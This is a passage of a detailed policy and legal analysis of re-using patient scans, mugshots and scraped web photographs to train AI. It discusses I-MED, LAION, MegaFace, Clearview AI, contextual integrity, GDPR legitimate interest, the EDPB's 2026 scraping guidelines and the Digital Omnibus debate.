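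Australia's rule is similar to the GDPR's. An organisation may use health information for a second purpose without consent only if an exception applies, and the usual exception requires the second purpose to be directly related to the first. I-MED argued that the rule didn't apply because the scans were no longer personal information. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, agreed in its July 2025 *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED* and closed the case without action. It therefore didn't decide whether training AI is directly related to giving a patient an X-ray.

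I-MED had done the following before sharing the data:

- It replaced names, addresses and patient numbers with codes by *hashing*, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same code and is hard to reverse.
- It shifted dates by a random amount.
- It merged unusual values into broad groups, so that, for instance, a very old patient would not stand out.
- It blacked out any text in a scan or near its edge.

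The contract also barred Annalise.ai from identifying patients or passing the data on. The process failed in what the regulator calls a very small number of cases, which Annalise.ai reported, and the companies deleted or corrected the material. The regulator's staff looked at samples and found nothing that identified anyone. The regulator presents the case as an example of good privacy practice, but adds that it is not endorsing I-MED's conduct and could still open an investigation.

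### What de-identification changes

De-identification meant that the purpose rule no longer applied to I-MED's data. It also lowered the risk to patients, since anyone who stole the files would get scans without names. Both effects matter more to most patients than whether they signed a form in 2020.

But a scan can identify someone even after every name and number is removed. In 2022 Packhäuser and colleagues trained a network that could tell whether two chest X-rays came from the same person about 96 percent of the time. Someone with a named X-ray of a patient could use such a network to search for the same patient's other X-rays. Few people have one, so the regulator's judgement that the risk was very low is still defensible. The EDPB would probably be stricter, because it gives less weight to a contractual ban and expects holders to consider whether records can be linked. European regulators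 also said in a 2014 opinion that anonymising personal data is itself a further use, which has to be compatible with the original purpose.

De-identification works badly for faces, because face recognition depends on the part of the picture that identifies people. The links in the HRT dataset also made people identifiable. Keyes and Austin followed the links almost a decade later and reconstructed 29 videos and the profiles behind them, even though some videos were private or gone. For 17 of them, they found a name, an email address or another account.

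Removing names doesn't settle whether the re-use was fair. An I-MED patient who objects to helping a company build a product has the same objection when their scans are coded, but is less able to act on it, because nobody can remove the scans without knowing which ones are theirs.

### Whether re-use is justified

Medicine provides the best argument for re-use. InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* reports that Annalise.ai's chest X-ray tool, trained on more than 800,000 images, can help detect conditions in under ten seconds. If I-MED had shared only the scans of patients who answered a letter asking for consent, there would have been fewer scans, and probably too few from people who are very ill, have moved or don't read English. A tool trained on that smaller set might work less well for those patients.

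NIST's images have also helped reveal bias in face recognition. In NIST's 2019 test of 189 algorithms, many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. Governments had already paid for the 18 million photographs used in the test. At FHIBE's cost of about $74 per usable image, collecting that many new ones would cost about $1.3 billion.

But NIST could have measured that difference with far fewer people. A test of false matches compares pairs of strangers, and *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If an algorithm wrongly matches one pair in a million, about 14,000 people give roughly 100 million pairs and so about 100 false matches, enough for a reasonable estimate. NIST sorted travellers into seven regions of the world, so it would have needed about 100,000 volunteers, or somewhat more because the same people appear in many pairs. With one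 picture each, 100,000 volunteers would cost roughly $7 million. Nobody is going to recruit enough volunteers for every test, though. NIST's current tests include searches of a gallery of 12 million people, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

Defenders of re-use also say that it is impossible to find everyone again. That is true of people in old mugshots, but I-MED had its patients' names and addresses, and the Korean ministry had a register of those who used its automated gates. Both could have announced the project and let people opt out before it started. Even in the HRT case, two outsiders managed to email seven of the people involved. (None replied.)

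The first argument against re-use is that it could weaken trust. People may avoid a clinic or hide things from a doctor if they expect their records to end up with a company. This is plausible, but none of the four cases provides evidence that anyone did either.

The problem is easier to see when people have little choice about being photographed. People under arrest can't refuse a mugshot, and visa applicants who refuse a photograph can't travel. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs an American group that campaigns against surveillance, told Keegan that there is no consent when police take such pictures by force. Children at the US border have even less say. Biometric Update's *DHS biometrics collected from migrant kids could solve FRT training dataset shortfalls* reports a calculation by *MIT Technology Review*. About 339,000 children arrived at the border with Mexico in 2022, and the faces of one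 percent of them would make a larger collection than nearly any now used to study how children's faces age. The calculation is hypothetical and doesn't show that officials enrolled any of these children. The Department of Homeland Security says it uses its technology within the law.

An agency that can compel people to hand over their pictures can easily collect faces, and the people least able to refuse supply the most pictures. Nearly half the photographs in the Multiple Encounter Dataset show Black people, who make up about 13 percent of the US population. Using such pictures to improve face recognition may spare some people a false match, but it also makes the police better at finding other people.

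I-MED's re-use of scans is easier to defend than South Korea's re-use, though neither asked for consent, because many patients will need another X-ray one day and so have a better claim to share in the benefits. I-MED's failure to tell its patients is harder to excuse, because a notice in 250 clinics would have cost very little and would have removed scans from the dataset only if someone objected.

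## Whether publicly visible pictures are free to use

I-MED dealt with patients and South Korea's justice ministry with travellers, so both had to explain why people photographed for one purpose should accept another. A developer who scrapes the web has no such relationship with the people shown, and usually gives a simpler defence:

1. The picture was public.
2. Anyone may look at what is public and learn from it.
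3. Training a model on a picture is a way of looking at it and learning from it.
4. So a developer needs no permission to train on it.

OpenAI and the face search company Clearview AI both defend their scraping by saying that the data were publicly available, as Solove and Hartzog report in *The Great Scrape* (2025). Nissenbaum had already described a version of this argument in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998), calling it the "knock-down" objection to privacy in public places. According to the objection, someone who walks through town in a red sweater can't expect other people to look away or to keep quiet about the sweater afterwards, because that would limit everyone else's freedom for the sake of a trivial fact.

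The American companies Lotus and Equifax used this reasoning in 1990 to defend a planned CD-ROM with the addresses, incomes and buying habits of about 120 million people. They dropped the product after about 30,000 letters of protest, but never accepted that it would have violated anyone's privacy.

### Who made the picture public

Solove and Hartzog distinguish three meanings of "public". It can describe what many people know or can see, or it can be an official label, as with court records that the law declares open. It can also mean "not private", but then a developer who calls a picture public is assuming what they need to prove. Developers tend to call a picture public if a crawler could copy it without a password. That includes selfies people posted for anyone to see, but also many pictures that the people shown never published.

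MegaFace is a face recognition dataset that researchers at the University of Washington built from Flickr photographs with Creative Commons licences. Its training set had 4.7 million pictures of about 672,000 people. Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, had given researchers links instead of pictures, so that photographs would become unavailable when users deleted them. The Washington team downloaded the pictures and passed on copies, which remained available even if users deleted the originals. In 2019 Kashmir Hill and Aaron Krolik of the *New York Times* traced some of the pictures to a mother who had put family snapshots on Flickr in 2005. Her daughter, by then a student, said she would have liked to be asked. The university stopped distributing MegaFace in 2020.

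The mother had chosen to post her pictures where strangers could see them, but many of the 170 photographs of Brazilian children that Human Rights Watch (2024) found through LAION-5B had probably had a very small audience. They came from personal blogs and photo-sharing sites, and the group could not find them with an ordinary online search. One shows a two-year-old touching the fingers of her newborn sister. Its caption and embedded data give both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born.

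In its Australian investigation, Human Rights Watch also found a close-up of two boys from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The video's maker had set it to "unlisted", which keeps a video out of YouTube's search results. Anyone with the link can still watch an unlisted video, but the setting is a clear sign that the maker didn't want a general audience.

In response to the Brazilian findings, LAION said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking such pictures off the internet, and that this was the best protection against misuse. But a family can take a picture down only if it knows the picture is there and controls the website, which is unlikely if a school or a hired photographer uploaded it. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that LAION later removed some of the children's photographs from its dataset.

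In September 2022 a Californian artist who uses the name Lapine found two photographs of her own face in LAION-5B. They were taken after procedures to treat a rare genetic disorder, according to Biometric Update's *Private medical record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset*. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* reports that her doctor took them in 2013 for her clinical file, and that she had signed a consent form for that purpose. The doctor died in 2018. Lapine believes that someone then stole the pictures and put them online, though nobody has established how they got there. PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022) quotes an interview in which she called it "the digital equivalent of receiving stolen property". LAION's policy at the time was to act on removal requests only if a picture came with identifying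 details such as a name or address, which hers did not.

If "public" means only that a crawler could reach the picture, Lapine's photographs were public, but that sense of the word doesn't support the argument that public pictures are free to use. People accept that others may look at a red sweater because its wearer chose to wear it outside. Neither Lapine nor the newborn in Brazil made a comparable choice.

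### Pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M

Expectant parents often choose to share ultrasound pictures, usually with friends and family. The pictures can show the mother's name, the hospital and the date of the scan. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for ultrasound pictures in LAION-400M, a forerunner of LAION-5B with 400 million captioned images.

The researchers first trained a classifier on 9,900 pictures, half of them pregnancy ultrasounds and half other images, including difficult cases such as other kinds of scans. It sorted 97 percent of the test pictures correctly. The classifier then flagged 1,364 images in LAION-400M. Removing duplicates left 1,045, and checking those by eye left 833. The researchers then used software to read any text in the 833 images and used Presidio, the program from the CommonPool audit, to flag private details.

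Presidio flagged at least one detail in 191 of the images, or 23 percent. It found more than one kind in 86 images and all four kinds in 18. To test these results, two of the researchers checked 200 images by hand. They measured *precision*, the share of flagged details that were right, and *recall*, the share of real details that the software found. Multiplying the number flagged by precision and dividing by recall gives a rough estimate of the true number.

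| Detail | Flagged | Precision | Recall | Estimated true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 228 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 404 |
| Places | 120 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 90 |
| Dates and times | 299 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 349 |
| Phone numbers | 30 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 25 |
| All | 677 | | | about 870 |

So the software probably missed more than it invented, mostly because it is bad at recognising names. (The paper's abstract mentions "thousands" of private details, but even with duplicates the count is 1,193.)

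The 833 images don't represent 833 patients, since some are stock photographs and 33 belong to a group that mostly shows ultrasound machines. Another 67 are in a group of baby shower invitations. These worry the researchers most because they tend to combine names with an address, a date and a phone number. Such an invitation was meant for a few dozen guests. The dataset draws on web pages saved up to 2021, so a child whose scan is in it would now be at least four, and had no say in whether it was posted.

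### Looking at one picture and collecting millions

Even if the person shown posted the picture publicly, that doesn't necessarily mean others may use it however they like. The best-known American ruling on this point is the US Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS journalist had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had alleged links to organised crime. The journalist wanted only matters of public record, which courts and police stations already had on file somewhere, and argued that Medico had almost no privacy left in them.

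The court disagreed, seeing "a vast difference" between files that someone might find by searching courthouses across the country and one computerised summary of them all. *Practical obscurity* is the protection people get when information about them is hard to gather. A web dataset removes much of it by putting pictures from millions of obscure pages into one searchable table.

The ruling concerns only what the government must release under the Freedom of Information Act, and doesn't forbid a private company to compile the same facts. A footnote mentions an earlier case in which the court held that a state can't punish someone for publishing a dead rape victim's name taken from public records.

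Nissenbaum makes the same point with an everyday example. One passer-by sees a tall, blond man in a blue polo shirt. Another sees him buying three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth sees him at a march for gay rights. None of them intrudes on him, but a file that combined all four sightings would reveal a lot about him. In 1998 somebody would have had to follow him around to compile that file, whereas now they can do it by using face recognition on photographs taken by strangers.

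Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, turned this into a general theory. Instead of asking whether information is public or private, she asks whether it moves in a way that fits the norms of the setting. An employer can expect to hear about an applicant's past jobs, for instance, but not about their marriage. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, lists the five features that describe any such flow. For the child's picture from Jordan's portfolio, they change as follows:

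| Feature | On Jordan's website | In a face recognition dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The child | The child |
| Sender | Jordan | A dataset curator |
| Recipient | Family, guests and possible clients | Any developer who downloads it |
| Type of information | What happened at a party | What the child's face looks like to a machine |
| Terms | People look and mostly forget | Developers copy it, keep it and may pass it on |

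Under contextual integrity, a flow of information that departs from the usual norms is suspect, but it can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting, or moral and political values in general, well enough. A photographer's portfolio exists to win clients and share memories, and face recognition serves neither purpose. It might serve wider values, for instance if the dataset helped to correct a serious bias. The theory doesn't rule out training on public pictures, but it requires a reason beyond their being public.

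Diamantis objects that the theory is too vague for a court to apply. If a practice is new, somebody has to decide which older practice it resembles. A developer's lawyers could compare training to an art student sketching in a gallery, and the child's lawyers could compare it to a stranger photocopying the family album. Diamantis expects that companies, with more money and more experience in court, would usually win such arguments.

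Nissenbaum raised the related problem that norms change, so people may come to expect scraping if it goes on for long enough. She answers that norms deserve protection only if they protect something valuable, such as people's ability to decide who knows what about them. This seems right, but it means the theory can't settle the matter alone. It clearly shows what changes when a family picture enters a dataset, but not how much the change matters.

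### Whether training is a kind of looking

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of annotations for nearly a million faces from the same Flickr collection that MegaFace used. The annotations included skin colour, estimates of age and gender, and the distances between facial features. IBM wanted to help make face recognition equally accurate for everyone. When Olivia Solon reported on the dataset for NBC News that March, a photographer with more than 700 pictures in it said that none of the people shown knew their pictures were being used this way. IBM replied that it had used only publicly available material, that only verified researchers could get access and that people could opt out. To opt out, photographers had to send IBM links to the pictures they wanted removed, but IBM had not published a list of the pictures it had used.

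Training AI on a publicly visible picture differs from looking at it. Training begins with copying the picture, and the developer can keep the copy for years. Datasets can also record facial measurements, such as the distance between the eyes, beside a link to the picture.

Defenders of training have a good reply, which is that the finished model is what matters, and that it learns general patterns. Each picture changes a network's weights very slightly. A face recognition network trained on MegaFace can compare people who were never in MegaFace, and it contains no list of those who were. Being in the training set therefore makes little difference to whether the police can find someone. That depends mostly on whether the person is in the collection they search. (Picture generators can sometimes reproduce a training example, although LAION disputes that models trained on its data reproduce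 personal data word for word.)

The argument that training is like looking and learning fits some developers better than others. It is fairly close to what a laboratory does when it downloads pictures, trains a network and deletes its copies. It does not fit a curator who publishes the collection, because anyone can then use it for any purpose. IBM attached its measurements to particular pictures, so they were not general patterns.

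Defenders of scraping also point to the value of open data. Search engines and many journalists and researchers depend on scraping. *Unfair Collection*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, gives the example of TurboVax, a bot that copied available vaccination appointments from government websites and posted them on Twitter. This is a good argument against banning all scraping, but it does little to justify scraping faces, because appointment times aren't personal data.

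Research on datasets can itself depend on scraped pictures. Human Rights Watch could find the children's pictures only because LAION had published its links, and outsiders cannot check a company's private training data this way. Lohanimit and colleagues had to scrape the web for ultrasounds to train their classifier. They promised not to share the pictures and to delete them, along with the trained models, when the project ended. A rule against all scraping of personal pictures would have stopped this work. Solove and Hartzog accept that a total ban would do serious damage, and propose that the law allow scraping in the public interest and restrict harmful or risky uses.

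The third reply is that freedom of expression includes the right to use public information. In 2025 a judge in Alberta, Canada, upheld the privacy commissioner's order against Clearview. But the judge held that the province's exception for public information was so narrow that it violated freedom of expression, because the consent rule would also apply to ordinary search engines. Legislators who want to stop face scraping therefore have to write rules that don't make it illegal to index the web.

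### How privacy laws treat public pictures

The GDPR has no general exemption for public data, so whoever copies an identifiable person's picture from an open website needs a legal ground. The only special treatment of public data is in Article 9, which bans most uses of health data and other sensitive data but lifts that ban for data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case against Meta, the Court of Justice ruled that this exception requires the person to have clearly and deliberately opened the data to the general public.

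This exception wouldn't cover Lapine's photographs, since she never published them. The GDPR applies to LAION's work even though she lives in California, because LAION is a German organisation. A woman who posts her own ultrasound on an open account may bring her health data under the exception, but a friend who reposts the picture from a closed group can't do so for her. Even where the exception applies, it lifts only the special ban, so the developer still needs an ordinary legal ground.

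American state privacy laws often exclude publicly available data from their definition of personal data. Oregon's definition, in *ORS 646A.570*, leaves out data that are lawfully available through government records or "widely distributed media", and data that a company reasonably believes the consumer lawfully made public. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Privacy Law FAQs for Businesses* states that publicly available data are not personal data.

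California's exemption also covers information from someone the consumer disclosed it to, unless the consumer restricted it to a specific audience. A 2025 bill, the California Legislature's *CA SB435*, proposed deleting that part. Under it, if the birthday child's parents let Jordan take photographs and never said who could see them, a company could argue that the pictures on Jordan's website aren't covered by the law. The company would have a harder time making that argument in Oregon, because the child's family didn't publish the picture, and it is doubtful that a photographer's portfolio counts as widely distributed media.

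Pimentel, Saunders and Dessaure note in *California Amends Key CCPA Definitions* that biometric information collected without a person's knowledge never counts as publicly available in California. A developer might therefore be free to copy the birthday picture, but the state's privacy law could still apply once the developer computes a face template from it. If Lapine's pictures were stolen, no state exemption would clearly cover them, because the exemptions generally require that someone made the information available lawfully.

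### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is the most severe test of the argument that publicly visible pictures are free to use, because it collected only images its crawlers could reach and used them to identify people. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes how the crawlers search the open internet for images of faces. Clearview stores each image with information such as the address of the page, and computes a face template. A police officer uploads a photograph of an unknown person, and the software returns similar faces with links to where they appeared. The company had more than three billion images when the *New York Times* exposed it in January 2020, and over 30 billion by 2024.

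The reply about general patterns doesn't defend Clearview, because whatever its network may have learned, its product is an index of particular people. Anyone who thinks that public pictures are free for every use has to accept that index. Someone who rejects the index can still defend training a picture generator, but needs a better argument than that the pictures were public. The case for Clearview is that it helps solve serious crimes, and investigators have used it to identify sexually abused children. This argument rests on the benefit, so it would apply equally to pictures that were never public.

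European regulators did not accept the defence:

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Several of these regulators also ordered Clearview to delete the data of people in their countries, and the EU has since banned untargeted scraping of face images for facial recognition databases. But Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, saying the company was ignoring the EU fines.

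Clearview appealed in Britain, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's privacy regulator, had no power to fine the company. According to Biometric Update, this was because Clearview worked only for foreign governments, whose activities the tribunal considered to be outside data protection law. The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that the ICO did have jurisdiction. According to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), the ICO won on three of its four grounds.

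More than three years after the fine, the British courts had ruled only on who has jurisdiction over Clearview's scraping. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* explains that the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law, so headlines saying that the Upper Tribunal had reinstated the fine weren't quite right. That decision may take a while, because the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission in December 2025 to go to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

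In the United States, people whose faces were in Clearview's database sued in several states, and a federal court in Chicago combined the cases. Because Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, the settlement that the judge approved in March 2025 gives the people in the lawsuit a claim to 23 percent of the company, and so a financial interest in its success. The claim is worth about $52 million at the $225 million valuation the parties used. They get money if Clearview goes public or is sold, or the court's representative can instead demand 17 percent of its revenue for a limited period. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the settlement doesn't require Clearview to stop scraping.

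## When European law allows training without consent

The regulators that fined Clearview ruled that it had no legal ground for its search engine, not that every developer who copies faces from the web breaks the law. A developer with a different product may have a legal ground, nearly always *legitimate interest* under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The other grounds seldom fit. For example, a developer who scrapes pictures has no contract with the people in them, and no law requires it to train a model.

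The most detailed official guidance on how this ground applies to scraping is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The EDPB adopted this draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. In mid-November its consultation page still listed only the first version. The draft covers private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI, or that train it on a dataset someone else scraped. It does not cover organisations that scrape only to supply others, probably including dataset curators such as LAION, but the GDPR still applies to them. A developer who trains on a curator's dataset is responsible for that use and needs a legal ground for it.

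### An image generator under the three conditions

A controller can rely on legitimate interest if its interest is lawful, it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Suppose a company in Lyon wants to build an image generator and sell subscriptions to it. The company plans to collect 100 million captioned pictures from the public pages of photo-sharing sites, including the one where Jordan, the events photographer, keeps a portfolio.

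The company's interest has to be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative, and most developers can meet this condition in a paragraph. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it isn't against the law, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. Developers of general-purpose models often don't know yet how their models will be used, so the EDPB advises them to describe their objective instead, for instance whether it is commercial or scientific.

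It is harder to show that the company needs the pictures. The test is whether they help it reach its aim and whether an equally effective method would intrude less. A generator that draws people has to learn from pictures of people. Blurring faces hardly affected object recognition in the ImageNet experiments, but a generator trained only on blurred faces would draw blurred faces. If a quarter of the pictures show faces, as in CommonPool, replacing those 25 million with pictures of paid volunteers would cost about $270 million at the $10.75 per image that FHIBE's vendors charged.

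So the company can plausibly argue that it needs some scraped faces, but not that it needs the names in the captions, the location tags or every photo of children at parties. The EDPB thinks narrowing the collection may be crucial to meeting this condition. It also accepts that the GDPR doesn't forbid training on very large amounts of data, as long as the developer leaves out personal data it doesn't need.

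Most disputes are about the balancing test. The company can count its own interest and its customers'. Against that, the EDPB lists people's interest in controlling what happens to their pictures, the risk of deepfakes, and a sense of surveillance that may make people post less. Private or sensitive pictures and pictures of children weigh more heavily. It also matters whether people could reasonably expect this use. In one of the EDPB's examples, a user can expect developers to scrape their data because the platform is open, doesn't prohibit scraping and tells users that it may happen. In another, users can't expect it because the platform blocks crawlers and expressly forbids AI training.

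Both examples are about people who upload their own data, and many people in photographs did not. The draft's reasoning would probably lead to these results for three pictures that the company's crawler might find:

| Picture | Could the person expect scraping? | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's selfie on an open platform that warns its users | Yes | For the company, if it adds safeguards |
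| Jordan's picture of the child at the party, on the same platform | No, since the child didn't post it | Against the company |
| An adult's selfie on a platform that forbids AI training | No | Probably against the company |

If the balancing test goes against a developer, the developer can add safeguards and repeat the test. The safeguards have to go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB suggests leaving out pages that require a login, publishing an up-to-date list of scraped websites, and letting people put themselves on an opt-out list before collection starts. It also recommends removing duplicates, since a model is more likely to memorise a picture that appears many times in its training data.

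None of the draft's seven examples is about an image generator, but two are similar. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and does nothing to protect them or prevent misuse, can't rely on legitimate interest. A company that trains a text generator only on material that people have manifestly made public, respects copyright opt-outs, limits memorisation and names its sources generally can. The company in Lyon falls somewhere in between. It would have a defensible case if it skipped sites that oppose scraping, filtered out pictures of children, removed names and locations, and let people object before training. Even then, it couldn't tell from most pictures whether the person shown had posted them. If it downloaded everything, it would probably fail.

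### Consent, notice and robots.txt

The EDPB says consent is "most probably not" an available ground for scraping, because a scraper can't find and ask everyone in advance. It also rejects the argument that people consent by posting. Some don't know that their data are online, and those who do have not agreed to a specific use.

Many websites have a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that crawlers should avoid, though crawlers can ignore it. Under the EDPB's draft, developers should exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping through such a file or through a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. A developer who scrapes these sites anyway will find it harder to argue that people expected the scraping. A missing robots.txt file isn't consent, however. The file protects the people in pictures only indirectly, since the website's owner writes it and may have other reasons for blocking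 crawlers, such as wanting to sell the same pictures to developers.

Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires anyone who obtains personal data from a third party to inform the people concerned, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Whether the effort is disproportionate depends on the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. In one example from the European Data Protection Board, a developer who collects twenty years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers doesn't have to contact thousands or millions of people individually. In another, a developer who collects the recent discussions of 5,000 forum members, with their names and email addresses, has to write to them.

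Developers who use the exception must still publish a notice that explains the purpose, the legal ground and the sources. If a complete list of sources would be too much work, they must list as many as they can and explain what is missing. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of web page addresses with the dates of collection. Jordan could use such a list to check whether the portfolio was collected, but the child's parents would first have to know that Jordan had posted the picture, and where.

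European regulators accept AI development as a legitimate interest, but relying on this basis often proves difficult in practice, according to *Digital Regulation* by Osborne Clarke, a law firm that advises companies. A developer has to judge for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, and may spend millions on training before learning that they weren't.

ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* makes the opposite complaint on behalf of the people pictured. It argues that people generally don't expect anyone to train models on their data, which is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's example of the open platform. It also argues that the right to object is largely theoretical after training, because one person's contribution is hard to remove. The EDPB acknowledges the second problem in its draft, which is one reason it recommends opt-outs before collection, though these help only people who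 hear about the project in time.

### Health, religion and sexuality in a picture

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of *special category data*, which include data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions, but legitimate interest isn't one of them, so pictures that reveal such information need more than a passed balancing test.

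Photographs often contain the sensitive information that Article 9 covers. Jordan's wedding pictures show who married whom, and a guest at a party may be wearing a headscarf or using a wheelchair. The Court of Justice reads the article's ban broadly. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, it held that a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation and so fall under the ban. In its 2023 ruling on Meta, it added that one sensitive item brings a whole batch of data under the ban if the company collects the batch without separating such items. Applied strictly, these rulings would make almost any crawl of 100 million photographs unlawful.

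Regulators have been less strict with images. In its 2020 guidelines on video cameras, the EDPB took the view that footage of someone in a wheelchair isn't in itself health data, but that Article 9 applies if the controller uses the footage to deduce something sensitive. That helps a developer whose model learns what a wheelchair looks like from thousands of pictures, but it helps less when a caption states the sensitive fact about a named person, like the one in CommonPool that named a student at a queer event.

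The exception for data that people have manifestly made public doesn't help with what others post about them. For sensitive data that a scraper picks up by accident, the EDPB therefore turns to a 2019 ruling on search engines, *GC and Others*. Four people wanted Google to remove links to pages about them. The court held that the ban applied to Google, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so Google didn't have to check every page on the web in advance. The EDPB thinks a developer may be able to use the same reasoning if all of these conditions hold:

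- What the developer does is relevantly similar to running a search engine.
- The sensitive data are incidental leftovers that the developer tried to avoid and did not want.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell beforehand whether the material contains such data.
- The developer does what it can to stop the data from spreading.

Under the last condition, the developer has to filter sources before the crawl, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, test whether anyone can extract such data from the model, and keep monitoring its outputs. The developer must also remove a person's sensitive data from the dataset if that person makes a plausible request. A company collecting pictures of skin diseases can't use this route, because it is collecting sensitive data on purpose.

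The comparison with search engines is disputable. A search engine can drop a link after a complaint, but a developer can't easily drop one picture from a finished model. However, anyone can find the sensitive page by searching for a person's name, while an image generator will usually produce nothing recognisable about that person. The EDPB warns that the ruling is not a general exemption.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

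A German court used similar reasoning a year before the EDPB's draft. In April 2025 Meta announced it would train its AI on the public posts, comments and photographs of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction before training began on 27 May, but the court refused on 23 May.

The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and no equally effective way to pursue it with less intrusion. In the balancing test, it gave weight to the fact that Meta was using only public data, which search engines could also find, and had told users about the plan in its apps and, where possible, by other means. It also gave weight to the fact that users could stop the training on their data by objecting or by making their posts private. The court relied on Meta's assurance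 that the training data would not include identifiers such as users' names, email addresses and postal addresses.

The court recognised that a user's post can contain sensitive information about somebody else, who has not made it public. Drawing on *GC and Others*, it held that the ban then applies to Meta only once that person asks for the information to be removed. This leaves the request to people who may never have had an account. Someone who appears in a cousin's holiday album wouldn't have received Meta's notice, and would have to find the picture before asking for its removal.

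The ruling supports scrapers less strongly than it supports Meta. Meta could reach its users through their accounts and offer them an opt-out, while the company in Lyon couldn't contact anyone in its pictures. The court also decided in urgent proceedings, after only a summary review, so a full trial could come out differently. But the court's view matched that of the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in Europe, which had decided two days earlier not to stop the training.

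### A rule for AI in the GDPR

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025, which would also have changed the definition of personal data, proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR. The article would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. It would keep the balancing test and add safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first rejected the idea. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in March, Latvia warned that a rule for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the compromise text of 15 April explicitly opposed Article 88c. By June, what was left of the reform had mostly moved into recitals and future EDPB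 guidance, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Industry groups objected in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital gives businesses too little certainty and that countries could interpret it differently.

Cyprus chaired the Council during the retreat, and Ireland took over in July. Campaigners at LobbyControl attribute what followed to lobbying. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) quotes a March email in which a Meta lobbyist asked a Danish official to discuss the Cypriot changes. The email shows that Meta was paying attention to the changes, but not that Meta affected the outcome.

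In September a leaked Irish draft brought the rule back as Article 88bis, without several of the Commission's safeguards. European teachers' unions complained in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped protections for children and safeguards on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. The draft of 2 October included a right to object, which some countries had pressed for, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 and published it the next day as document ST 14756/2026.

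KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that this text would let a controller use personal data to develop or operate an AI system on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. The balancing test would still apply, because it is part of that ground. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to AI whatever the legal ground. Special category data could remain in a training set only incidentally. A controller that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

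The privacy group noyb calls the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would make AI processing automatically lawful, including for people who have never been customers of an AI company and for data they entered decades ago. It adds that the GDPR already contains the right to object and the general duty to take protective measures, so repeating them adds no protection. It argues that the plan would benefit big American companies most, as they hold far more data than their European competitors.

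Going by KIberblick's account of the text, "automatically lawful" is an overstatement. The company in Lyon would find it easier to show that it has a legitimate interest, but would still have to show that it needs the pictures and that the people in them don't have stronger interests. noyb is right that the safeguards add little for scraped photographs. People can already object to any use based on legitimate interest, though a controller can override an objection if it has compelling grounds. The Commission's version would have let people object without giving a reason. noyb fears that courts would treat the new article as a sign that the balancing test should usually favour AI, which is a reasonable but uncertain prediction.

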